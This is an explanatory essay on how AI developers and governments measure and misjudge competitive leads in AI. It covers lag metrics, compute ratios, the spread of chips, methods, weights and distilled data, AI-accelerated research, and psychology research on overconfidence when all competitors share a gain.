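# How AI developers and governments misjudge their lead when the inputs to progress spread

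## What a lead in AI is, and which inputs to progress spread

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time between one developer reaching a level of ability and a competitor reaching it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on estimates of their lead when they decide how long to test a system before releasing it. The governments of the United States and China rely on estimates of theirs when they set budgets or restrict the sale of chips. One reason these estimates can be wrong is that whatever improved the leader's systems, such as cheaper computing power or a published method, may have improved its competitors' systems too.

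Estimates of a lead can differ widely even for a single model. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared it with American models. Based on DeepSeek's published test results, CAISI judged the model about as capable as American models that were then two months old. On CAISI's own tests, some of which use unpublished questions, it performed like a model eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put it roughly three to six months behind in reasoning. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests, and people also use "behind" to mean several different quantities.

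### Months, points and compute

An actor is a company or state that develops AI in competition with others. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. Developers keep some models private, so most measurements cover the public frontier, which counts only released models. A lead is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it, and the same interval is the follower's lag. The capability gap, by contrast, is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower on the same date.

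In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone may download and run. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Anthropic's newest model scored 368. The lag was therefore 93 days and the capability gap was 31 points. Converting days into points requires knowing how fast the frontier is rising.

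The speed at which the frontier advances varies. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or around 7 points on an index that combines many tests into one score. For the first months of 2026 it found a gap of four months, or 8 points. A month therefore corresponded to about 2.3 points in the earlier estimate and 2 in the later one. These figures are rounded, so the change may mean little, but the rate isn't fixed. If the frontier advances faster, the same gap in points amounts to fewer months. Points on different indexes also aren't equivalent. On the scale that CAISI uses, every 200 points triple the odds that a model solves a given task.

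The size of the lead also depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts open-weight models four months behind overall in May 2026 and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

The measured lag also depends on the day. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka put its lag at 64 days. Over the next 29 days the lag grew to 93, although neither Kimi nor the model it had matched had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model. Someone who measures just before a release will therefore report a larger lead than someone who measures just after it.

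Raschka's method measures how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now, but a leader usually wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the *present* frontier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) separated these two questions in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, when Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's index. For the second question, the trend in Chinese models pointed to a lag of 11 months in matching Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. Unlike the first figure, which is a measurement, the second is a forecast that rests on guesses about compute, talent and how much AI will speed up its own development, so strictly speaking nobody knows the length of the lead at the frontier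 until the follower gets there.

All these figures use the public frontier. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. scaling01 gives the example of Anthropic, whose staff had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

A lead in compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with models, can be measured as a ratio of resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together. This ratio leaves out how well each company uses its compute. Effective compute, which multiplies compute by the efficiency of the methods, would account for this, but outsiders rarely know a company's efficiency.

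Such a ratio of compute does not convert directly into a lead in time. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no more hardware on the way would need about two years to make up the difference through better methods. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese companies short of compute, trail by only a few months on tests. The lag can be shorter than the calculation suggests because companies use compute for experiments and serving customers as well as for training, the leader's competitors buy more hardware too, and a follower can save effort by drawing on the leader's work.

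### What goes into progress, and how it reaches rivals

AI progress depends mainly on five inputs: compute, algorithms, data, trained weights and skilled people. Any of them can become a shared input, meaning one that raises the capability of every competitor who can use it, not just its originator's.

**Compute** reaches rivals as chips or as rented time on someone else's chips. A chipmaker that sells the same processor to everyone helps all its customers at once, unless a government restricts sales. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, according to the Modern War Institute article, the White House let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. However, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that most of each company's American-licensed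 allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. This access may also have been brief, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. A developer that cannot buy chips may still rent them through a cloud provider or obtain smuggled ones, and Epoch AI lists both among the ways Chinese laboratories could get more compute.

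**Algorithms** spread mainly because researchers publish them. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, gives the best-known example. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Secrecy slows this spread less than one might expect, because a product can show that a method works even if its maker doesn't explain it. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and could focus on it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

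**Trained weights** combine the results of the other inputs. Anyone who downloads them can use and modify the product of an expensive training run without paying for it. The Modern War Institute article describes how outside developers produced adapted versions of Meta's LLaMA model within weeks of its weights leaking in March 2023. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta in turn reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out what DeepSeek had done.

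Spies can also steal model weights by copying the files. Arbel and Tokson argue that models in the networked data centres of private companies are easier targets than nuclear secrets in government facilities. They cite at least one known breach of a major AI company in which intruders took proprietary data. It is much harder to establish how much theft has contributed to anyone's progress, since victims may never notice the loss and thieves have no reason to disclose it.

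**Data** can spread through shared public sources, but American companies worry about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 three US agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation mostly helps a follower catch up, because it offers no obvious way to surpass the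 model that supplies the answers. The leader can also withhold its strongest models from the public.

**Skilled people** take unwritten knowledge with them when they change jobs. A company that hires a competitor's researcher can learn which experiments failed, which may save it months. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories, so hiring does not necessarily favour the follower. A country can also train its own researchers. The Modern War Institute article cites a tracker of where top AI researchers work, which shows the American share falling from 59 to 42 percent between 2019 and 2022 and the Chinese share rising from 11 to 28 percent. R1 had roughly two hundred authors, nearly all of whom had studied at Chinese universities. A narrowing lead therefore does not prove that something leaked, since the follower may have become better at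 research.

These inputs spread at very different speeds. Open weights are available to everyone with suitable hardware on the day of release. A published or demonstrated method takes longer, because somebody has to make it work and then train a model with it. Epoch AI observes that even a follower who understood a new method at once might need three months for the training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Chips, power stations and data centres take longer to acquire, and a government can interrupt the supply. Skill in fitting a general model to one organisation's problems also spreads slowly, because it depends heavily on knowing the organisation.

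Some technologies hardly spread at all. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage depends on factories, capital and unwritten manufacturing knowledge. Lithography matters directly to AI because the supply of compute depends on it. Rivals may therefore copy an AI developer's newest algorithm within months, while its country's advantage in chips lasts for years.

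Analysts disagree about how much protection the slow-spreading inputs give a leader. In the Modern War Institute article, Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons. Very few countries have built a bomb, even though the physics of fission is in textbooks, because states can withhold the materials. He thinks AI chips are too widely traded for that to work, and expects the advantage to go to whoever puts new models to use fastest. Epoch AI holds that compute is still the biggest factor in deciding who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that copying and distillation together make up for a tenfold shortage. Both could be partly right, since a military can make good use of models that are a few months old. Either way, a follower doesn't catch up just because a gain spreads, since a gain that reaches leader and follower equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

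### Four kinds of error

Suppose a laboratory announces that it is a year ahead, and a competitor matches its best model after four months. At least four things could have happened:

1. The laboratory was wrong about its own level. Its model may have done well on tests because similar questions were in the training data, and less well on anything new.
2. It was wrong about the competitor's level. The competitor may have had a strong model that it had not yet released.
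3. It knew both levels and was wrong about how long the lead would last. It may have assumed, for instance, that nobody could copy its new method.
4. Its executives never believed the figure. They said "a year" because they were raising money or lobbying a legislature.

People often confuse three errors that need largely different remedies: misjudging one's own model, misjudging a competitor's current model, and misjudging how quickly that competitor will improve. Better testing helps a laboratory that has misjudged its own model but provides no information about a competitor's. Intelligence about a competitor's current work doesn't establish how quickly that competitor will improve. The errors can also cancel out. A laboratory that overrates itself and its rival by the same amount will estimate its lead correctly by accident, and will have no reason to look for its mistakes.

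Public claims need the most care, since whoever makes a false claim may not believe it. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gave a training cost of $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek obtained by distillation. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that DeepSeek's managers misjudged their own position, since a company can know exactly what it spent and publish a smaller number. But in that case, an American official who believed the figure would have been wrong about a rival's costs.

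To show that an estimate was mistaken, we need a dated judgement, a defined measure and a later outcome. "China is behind" lacks all three. The forecast "No open-weight model will score 368 on the Artificial Analysis index before June 2027" includes a measure and a deadline, so anyone will be able to check it if the date of the forecast is recorded. Judgements about a rival's present level are harder to check because the later outcome is usually the arrival of better evidence, such as a release, a leaked document or an archive that opens decades later. That evidence has to show where the rival stood on the date of the judgement. If a rival was far behind in January and improved sharply in June, the improvement does not show that January's estimate was wrong.

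If a forecaster gave a rival a one-in-five chance of catching up within a year and the rival did catch up, that alone does not make the forecast a mistake. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether the odds were good. Many forecasts also depend on assumptions. An analyst who predicted in mid-2025 that Chinese developers would stay short of compute, assuming that Washington would keep refusing to license the H200, may have understood those developers well but misjudged US policy.

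## What happens to the gap when every developer gets the same gain

When AI becomes cheaper to build, a developer that is behind can soon do what only the leader could do before. The same fall in cost also lets the leader build something better, so the developer that is behind may seem to be catching up even if the gap hasn't narrowed.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling training costs. Costs fall because chips deliver more computation per dollar and because better algorithms need less of it. Training a model to classify 93 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every actor, including the richest, gets a better model for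 the same money.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. As costs fall, the large investor becomes able to, then the company and finally the individual. By that time the other two have moved well past X. Someone who tracked only X would see a gap open and then close completely, although the large investor was ahead throughout. To know whether a follower is catching up, we have to compare its progress with the leader's over the same period.

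### From a ratio of compute to a lead in months

We can calculate the lead from two numbers. Let R be the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, and let g be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. After t years the follower has g^t times as much as it has today, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Solving for t gives:

**lead in years = log(R) / log(g)**

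This assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both developers grow at the same steady rate, and that every gain reaches both at once.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the leader has ten times as much as the follower. The lead is log(10)/log(10), or one year. Then somebody publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient, and both developers adopt it. The ratio is still ten, so the follower still needs 12 months to reach the leader's new level. But a leader that thinks it alone has the method will compute a ratio of thirty and a lead of log(30)/log(10) years, or about 18 months, which is nearly six months too long.

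The size of this mistake is log(3)/log(10) years, or about six months, whatever the true ratio is. Two developers that are level could therefore each believe they are six months ahead if each thinks it alone has the method. A leader can also underestimate its lead. If it alone has the method but assumes that its rival has copied it, it will compute a lead of 12 months when its true lead is 18.

The length of a lead depends on the growth rate as much as on the ratio. If effective compute starts to grow a hundredfold a year for both developers, the same tenfold ratio is a lead of log(10)/log(100) years, or 6 months. On the day of the change, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute, and its model is better by the same amount as before. If it tracks only the ratio, it has no reason to notice that its lead in time has halved.

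Measured lags can also mislead for a while after a shared gain. Raschka's method measures the lag from the date when the leader had the follower's present ability. If both developers become three times as efficient overnight, the follower jumps to a level that the leader reached about six months earlier. Its measured lag drops from 12 months to about six, then climbs back to 12 over the following year. Throughout that year, the follower still needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level.

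*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. The result is very uncertain, with estimates from 1 (no improvement) to 50. In a separate essay on software progress, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

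These figures leave out the growth in compute itself. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale. By their central estimate of how much compute raises a model's score, that corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year, which would make a tenfold ratio a lead of roughly eight months. Using each Llama family's figure separately gives six to ten months. With Dotterrer's threefold yearly gain and no growth in hardware, the same ratio was a lead of about two years, so someone who knows the ratio exactly can still badly misjudge the lead.

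The ratio can change too. Pilz and colleagues note that investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's only fivefold, the ratio doubles every year. The follower would now need 17 months to reach the leader's current level, and a year later it would need 22 months to reach the leader's new level.

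### Gains that arrive late, or pay more at large scale

Developers don't usually get a new method at the same time. Suppose the leader in the example discovers the threefold gain and the follower obtains it four months later. For those four months, the leader has thirty times the follower's effective compute. But the follower will have the method long before it reaches the leader's present level, so it still gets there in 12 months. If the leader calculates its lead from the thirtyfold ratio, it will get 18 months, which is six months too long.

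A single secret therefore adds little to the lead unless it lasts, but a steady supply of short-lived secrets can add something. Suppose better methods and hardware each contribute a factor of about 3.2 to the tenfold yearly growth. If every new method reaches the follower four months late, the lead settles at 14 months instead of 12. The leader keeps the extra two months only as long as it continues to discover new methods.

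The delay before others reproduce an advance varies a great deal. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes how a small academic team with limited public information took seven months to build RoseTTAFold, an imitation of Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI also passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind OpenAI's o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. If that is true, the method stayed secret for much less time than the four months between o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

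Copying also gets less useful as the follower catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the spread of knowledge as proportional to the remaining gap, so a follower close behind has little left to copy and must rely on its own research.

Some methods never spread fully. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and that Google, Meta and Amazon design chips for their own use. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), shared and proprietary techniques contribute about equally to efficiency gains in models below the frontier, but proprietary ones matter less in advancing the frontier. This is some reason to doubt a leading laboratory's claim that it owes its position mainly to secret methods.

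Even a method that reaches everyone at once may help the leader more. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly with large amounts of compute. The older approach would need 20 to 50 times as much compute to match the transformer, which they class as dependent on scale. Rotary embeddings, a better way to encode word order, gave a gain equivalent to about 1.7 times as much compute, and they help small models too.

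They then tested several methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two variants of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to one another, made the smaller model markedly less efficient than the baseline, but the larger model roughly matched the baseline's efficiency. This fits the idea that some methods need scale, but neither variant beat the baseline at either size, and results from two small models can't establish what happens at the frontier.

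Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer stronger evidence. They trained transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that early transformers had an advantage of about 350-fold. They attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on model scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. They estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have made training very small models only 20 times more efficient, a smaller gain than came from cheaper chips.

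The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that it spans about five orders of magnitude of compute, and suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Still, if a published method gives the leader a sixfold gain and the follower a threefold gain, the ratio in our example rises from ten to twenty and the lead grows from 12 months to almost 16. A leader that ignored all published methods because every developer has them would then underestimate its lead.

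### A constant lag with a shrinking gap

Most arguments about whether followers are catching up compare test scores, and the answer can depend on the choice of scale. Researchers often measure language models by their *loss*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Each reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If the leader always has ten times the follower's compute and both increase their compute tenfold a year, the lead stays at 12 months, but the difference in loss shrinks by about 30 percent a year.

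That figure comes from the formula in Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where the part of the loss above a fixed floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155. The paper's own scenario is more extreme. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every model forever, while the leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The difference in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, so the leader's model eventually predicts text hardly any better, despite its much larger budget.

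But even as the gap between their models closes, the meek developer falls further behind in time every year. Under the same assumptions, its model after ten years only matches what the leader had almost five years earlier.

Ho and colleagues' capability scale rises with the logarithm of compute, so a constant compute ratio produces a constant gap. They also relate that scale to task length, which is the time a person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. The table applies these relationships to the example with a tenfold ratio and tenfold yearly growth, with the follower starting at a task length of one hour.

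| Measure | Today | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 12 months | 12 months |
| Gap in loss (today = 100) | 100 | 70 |
| Gap on Ho and colleagues' scale | 0.39 units | 0.39 units |
| Task length, leader and follower | 4 hours and 1 hour | 17 hours and 4 hours |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right measure of the gap depends on what the model is for. The paper proves that on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually vanishes even if the leader's compute grows much faster. On most measures without a maximum, the gap persists or grows. A programmer who checks a model's work every few hours mainly wants each short piece to be correct, and will soon find a cheap model good enough. A programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep paying for the best model.

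Direct competition is different because a small advantage can matter a great deal. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion and is good enough for most players, but it would still lose to a stronger program. Pilz and colleagues give another example, algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit. A laboratory competing for a winner-takes-all contract may therefore be right to worry about a gap that its ordinary customers can't detect.

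All of this concerns the long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap that will eventually close may first widen for years. They also assume that gains in hardware and algorithms reach every developer, and acknowledge that secrecy would make the gap close more slowly.

### How developers with less compute keep up

A follower can reduce the effective ratio only through gains that help it more than they help the leader. The most dramatic such gain comes when the leader releases the weights of its best model and the follower downloads them. The leader's remaining advantage in capability is then whatever it hasn't released. If its next model is three months ahead of the released one, its lead is three months, even if it has a hundred times as much compute as anyone else.

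To train a substantially better model, a follower still needs chips for experiments and for the training run. It also needs compute to make use of published research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once and none can get ahead. Real laboratories that shared every finding would still have different amounts of compute for applying those findings.

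A follower without the leader's weights needs another way to make up for having less compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether companies with about a tenth of the leading laboratories' compute could do this by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models.

Scarcity might encourage invention, because a company that can't afford huge training runs has more reason to try risky ideas that could save compute. DeepSeek has developed several efficient methods. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and richer companies can run more of them. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI observes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google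 and OpenAI, and thinks that if either side has an advantage in talent, it is probably the richer one.

Followers that copy evidently still need to do their own research. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models.

Distillation more clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI estimated how much initial training compute it saves by looking at smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The saving was several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test but only severalfold on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores fell with model size, from 71.5 percent for R1 to 62.1 for a version with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 for one with 1.5 billion. On the mathematics test even the smallest version scored 83.9 percent, against R1's 97.3,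 so the mathematics results alone would greatly overstate how much ability distillation transferred.

Broader comparisons are scarce. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound on the benefit of distillation, because other techniques contributed. It concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It cautions that distilled models may be better at particular tests than at work in general, and that a model probably still needs large-scale trial-and-error training of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

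If we take "several times" to mean threefold, the ratio in our example falls from ten to 3.3 and the lead from 12 months to a little over six. The shorter lead is closer to the few months that separate the best open-weight models from the public frontier. This could be a coincidence, because the growth rate and the size of the distillation gain are both guesses.

Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between Chinese and American companies hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap probably hasn't either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the time it takes to expand chip production. This forecast depends heavily on compute, so a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, or a change in American chip policy, could make it wrong.

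### AI that speeds up AI research

So far the growth rate has been the same for everyone, or has differed only because of spending. AI systems that do AI research could change that. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. In the formula, doubling the speed of progress turns tenfold yearly growth into hundredfold.

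If both developers speed up, a lead of 12 months shrinks to six, as before. If only the leader does, its effective compute grows a hundredfold in a year while the follower's grows tenfold, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to 100. At its old rate, the follower would then need 24 months to reach the leader's year-end level. A leader that knows only that its own research has sped up can't tell whether its lead is growing or shrinking.

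The lead could grow because the leader is the first to have the best AI systems for research, can use them to build better ones, and has more compute to run them on. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the capability gap between rich and poor developers even if the compute gap stayed fixed, although in April 2026 it judged the benefits so far to be noticeable but not decisive.

The opposing argument is that a follower can start from the latest model it can get. Suppose a company uses one model to help build a second, and the second to help build a third. A competitor with access to the third can use it for its own research without building the first two, having spent far less to reach that point. If this happened after every generation, the leader would pay for most of the acceleration and its rivals would share in it.

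The fast-follower argument only holds if the competitor can get the leader's model. The leader could keep its best model for internal use and sell weaker ones, or limit how much research customers can do with the best one. Even if the competitor stole the weights, with a tenth of the compute it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, and it would have fewer chips to test their ideas on. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a leader will pull away because its models are smarter, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will pull away because it can run more of them.

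Compute may also limit how far the leader can accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model in which a better algorithm raises capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. Automated researchers might discover several such algorithms in a month, but the company would still have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods depend on scale, researchers may not recognise them in small experiments. That would slow down every developer, especially a follower with few chips.

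Whether AI research can accelerate itself without more hardware depends on how much software progress each increase in research effort produces. Epoch AI explains that above a threshold, each round of improvement speeds up the next, while below it the process gradually dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

A lead could also widen without self-improving AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how a company or country that uses more AI collects more data to improve it, and can reinvest the earnings in data centres. A rival that downloaded or stole the leader's best model would not get the leader's customers or data centres.

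## Why competitors credit themselves with advantages that everyone has

A leader that wrongly thinks it alone has a new method will overestimate its lead, but it can correct the error by learning that its rivals have the method too. Psychologists have found a related error, the shared-circumstance effect, that is harder to correct. People tend to think they are more likely to win when conditions are easy for all competitors, and less likely when conditions are hard for all, even if they know the conditions are the same for everyone.

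Some competitors may have good reason to become more confident. A headwind slows a tall cyclist more than a short one, so it improves the short cyclist's chances. But if exactly one person can win, the competitors' chances add up to 100 percent, so one person's chances can rise only if someone else's fall. When nearly all of them become more confident at once, some of them are wrong.

### Grades, trivia and poker

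Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, demonstrated the effect in six experiments with university students. In the first, 46 students imagined a sociology course in which only a fixed share of the class could get each grade. Some read that the professor had fallen behind and would hand out the list of exam topics late. Others read that the professor had dropped a unit and would use the time for review. Although the whole class got the same news, students expected, on average, to finish at the 61st percentile after the bad news and at the 71st after the good news. A group that read neither expected to finish at the 68th, so most of the difference came from the bad news.

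The students may have forgotten about their classmates. To make them harder to forget, the researchers asked another 89 students how various events would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a class. One event was the instructor adding ten points to everyone's final score. Forty-two students correctly answered that this would make no difference, but 45 thought it would help them. Another event was the instructor setting an exam meant for graduate students. Seventy thought this would hurt their chances, and only 2 thought it would help.

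The researchers then studied real opponents by pairing up 50 students, who talked for five minutes and then estimated their chances of beating each other at trivia in 30 categories. Those who answered in percentages gave themselves a 63 percent chance in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and 19 percent in hard ones, such as baroque music. Two typical opponents' estimates therefore added up to 126 percent in an easy category and 38 percent in a hard one. All 50 students were more confident about the easy categories.

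Two habits could produce this pattern. *Egocentrism* is giving more weight to one's own strengths and weaknesses than to an opponent's. *Focalism* is giving more weight to whichever side the question is about. When people estimate their own chances of winning, both habits lead them to focus on themselves, so researchers can't tell from the answers which habit is responsible.

To separate egocentrism from focalism, the researchers recruited 160 students and asked half of them to rate their opponent's chances rather than their own. If only egocentrism were at work, these students would still think mainly about themselves and rate the opponent's chances lower in easy categories, by as much as the other students rated their own chances higher. If only focalism were at work, they would think mainly about what the opponent knew and rate the opponent's chances higher in easy categories.

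The result fell in between. Students judging their own chances put them at 55 percent in easy categories and 25 percent in hard ones, a difference of 30.2 points. Students judging their opponent's chances put them at 48 percent in easy categories and 57 percent in hard ones, a difference of 9.1 points in the opposite direction. Both habits therefore seem to matter. If their effects add up, egocentrism accounts for about 20 points of the original difference and focalism for about 11.

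Students who imagined playing a stranger were 32 points more confident in easy categories than in hard ones, but the difference was only 11 points for students who imagined playing a friend.

In the last experiment, 97 students played poker for chips. In half the hands, some cards were wild, meaning a player could count them as any card. Everyone had the same chance of receiving a wild card, yet players bet 23 to 29 percent more when wild cards were in play. They bet more even before looking at their cards, so they weren't just overrating a good hand. Their self-reported poker experience made no detectable difference.

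### When people can lose money

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) studied competition for money by letting people choose whether to enter a simulated market. Chance determined how the entrants ranked in some rounds, and skill determined it in others. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such experiments, entrants together earned an average of $16.87 a round when chance set the ranking and lost an average of $1.56 when skill did. They lost money collectively in 6 percent of the chance rounds and 42 percent of the skill rounds.

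More people entered when skill set the ranking than when chance did. Enjoyment of risk alone would not explain the difference, so confidence in their own skill seems to have drawn in the extra entrants. Camerer and Lovallo also describe a mistake they call *reference group neglect*. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that people who had volunteered for a contest of skill seemed to forget that their opponents had volunteered too, and also thought themselves skilled. A laboratory that hires brilliant researchers could make the same mistake, because its staff may be far better than most engineers but only average among its competitors' staff.

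Business owners similarly rate their own prospects above those of others. In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81 percent put their own chances of success at 70 percent or more, but only 39 percent thought any business like theirs had such good chances. Some may have had better prospects than their competitors, but probably not that many.

But people aren't overconfident in every market. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, found that too many people entered contests with easy tasks, while people tended to avoid contests with hard ones. Collins describes another experiment from the same year in which too many people entered an industry that looked easy and too few entered one that looked difficult. A theory that people always overrate themselves can explain the crowding but not the shortage.

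### How a careful estimate can produce the same error

Carelessness may not fully explain the effect. People usually know more about themselves than about their opponents, so a surprising result should change their view of themselves more. Moore and Healy develop this idea in *Bayesian Overconfidence*. "Bayesian" refers to the standard way of combining an earlier expectation with new evidence, giving more weight to more reliable evidence.

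Suppose two developers adopt the same published training method. Each expects it to add 10 points to its model's test score, with a standard deviation of 10 points and therefore a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 100. Half of that variance comes from uncertainty about how well the method works for everyone, and half from uncertainty about how well it suits each developer. The method then adds 20 points for both. Each developer tests its own model and measures the gain correctly, but knows that such tests have a typical error of 5 points, or a variance of 25.

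If all these quantities follow bell curves, each developer should make two adjustments:

- **Its own gain.** It should move its estimate from 10 towards 20 by a fraction of 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. That gives 18.
- **Its rival's gain.** Its own test provides evidence about the rival only through the half of the variance that they share. The fraction is therefore 50/(100 + 25), or 0.4, which gives 14.

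Each developer concludes that it has gained four points on the other.

| What happens | Estimate of own gain | Estimate of rival's gain | Apparent change in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 20 points | 18 | 14 | 4 points better |
| Neither gains anything | 2 | 6 | 4 points worse |
| Both gain 20 points, and each also tests the other's model | 18.6 | 18.6 | None |

Neither developer has reasoned badly, since their errors would average out to zero across many methods, some better than expected and some worse. But both will tend to overrate their position when a method works surprisingly well for everyone, and to underrate it when a method disappoints everyone. If they knew the method suited them equally well, each would estimate 18 for both developers, and the imagined advantage would disappear.

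In the example, a developer that overrates its position also underrates its own progress, estimating it at 18 points instead of 20. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports this combination in experiments. On easy tasks, people underestimated their own performance but still believed that they had beaten others. On difficult tasks, they overestimated their performance but believed that others had beaten them. A developer may therefore underestimate its own model and still exaggerate its lead.

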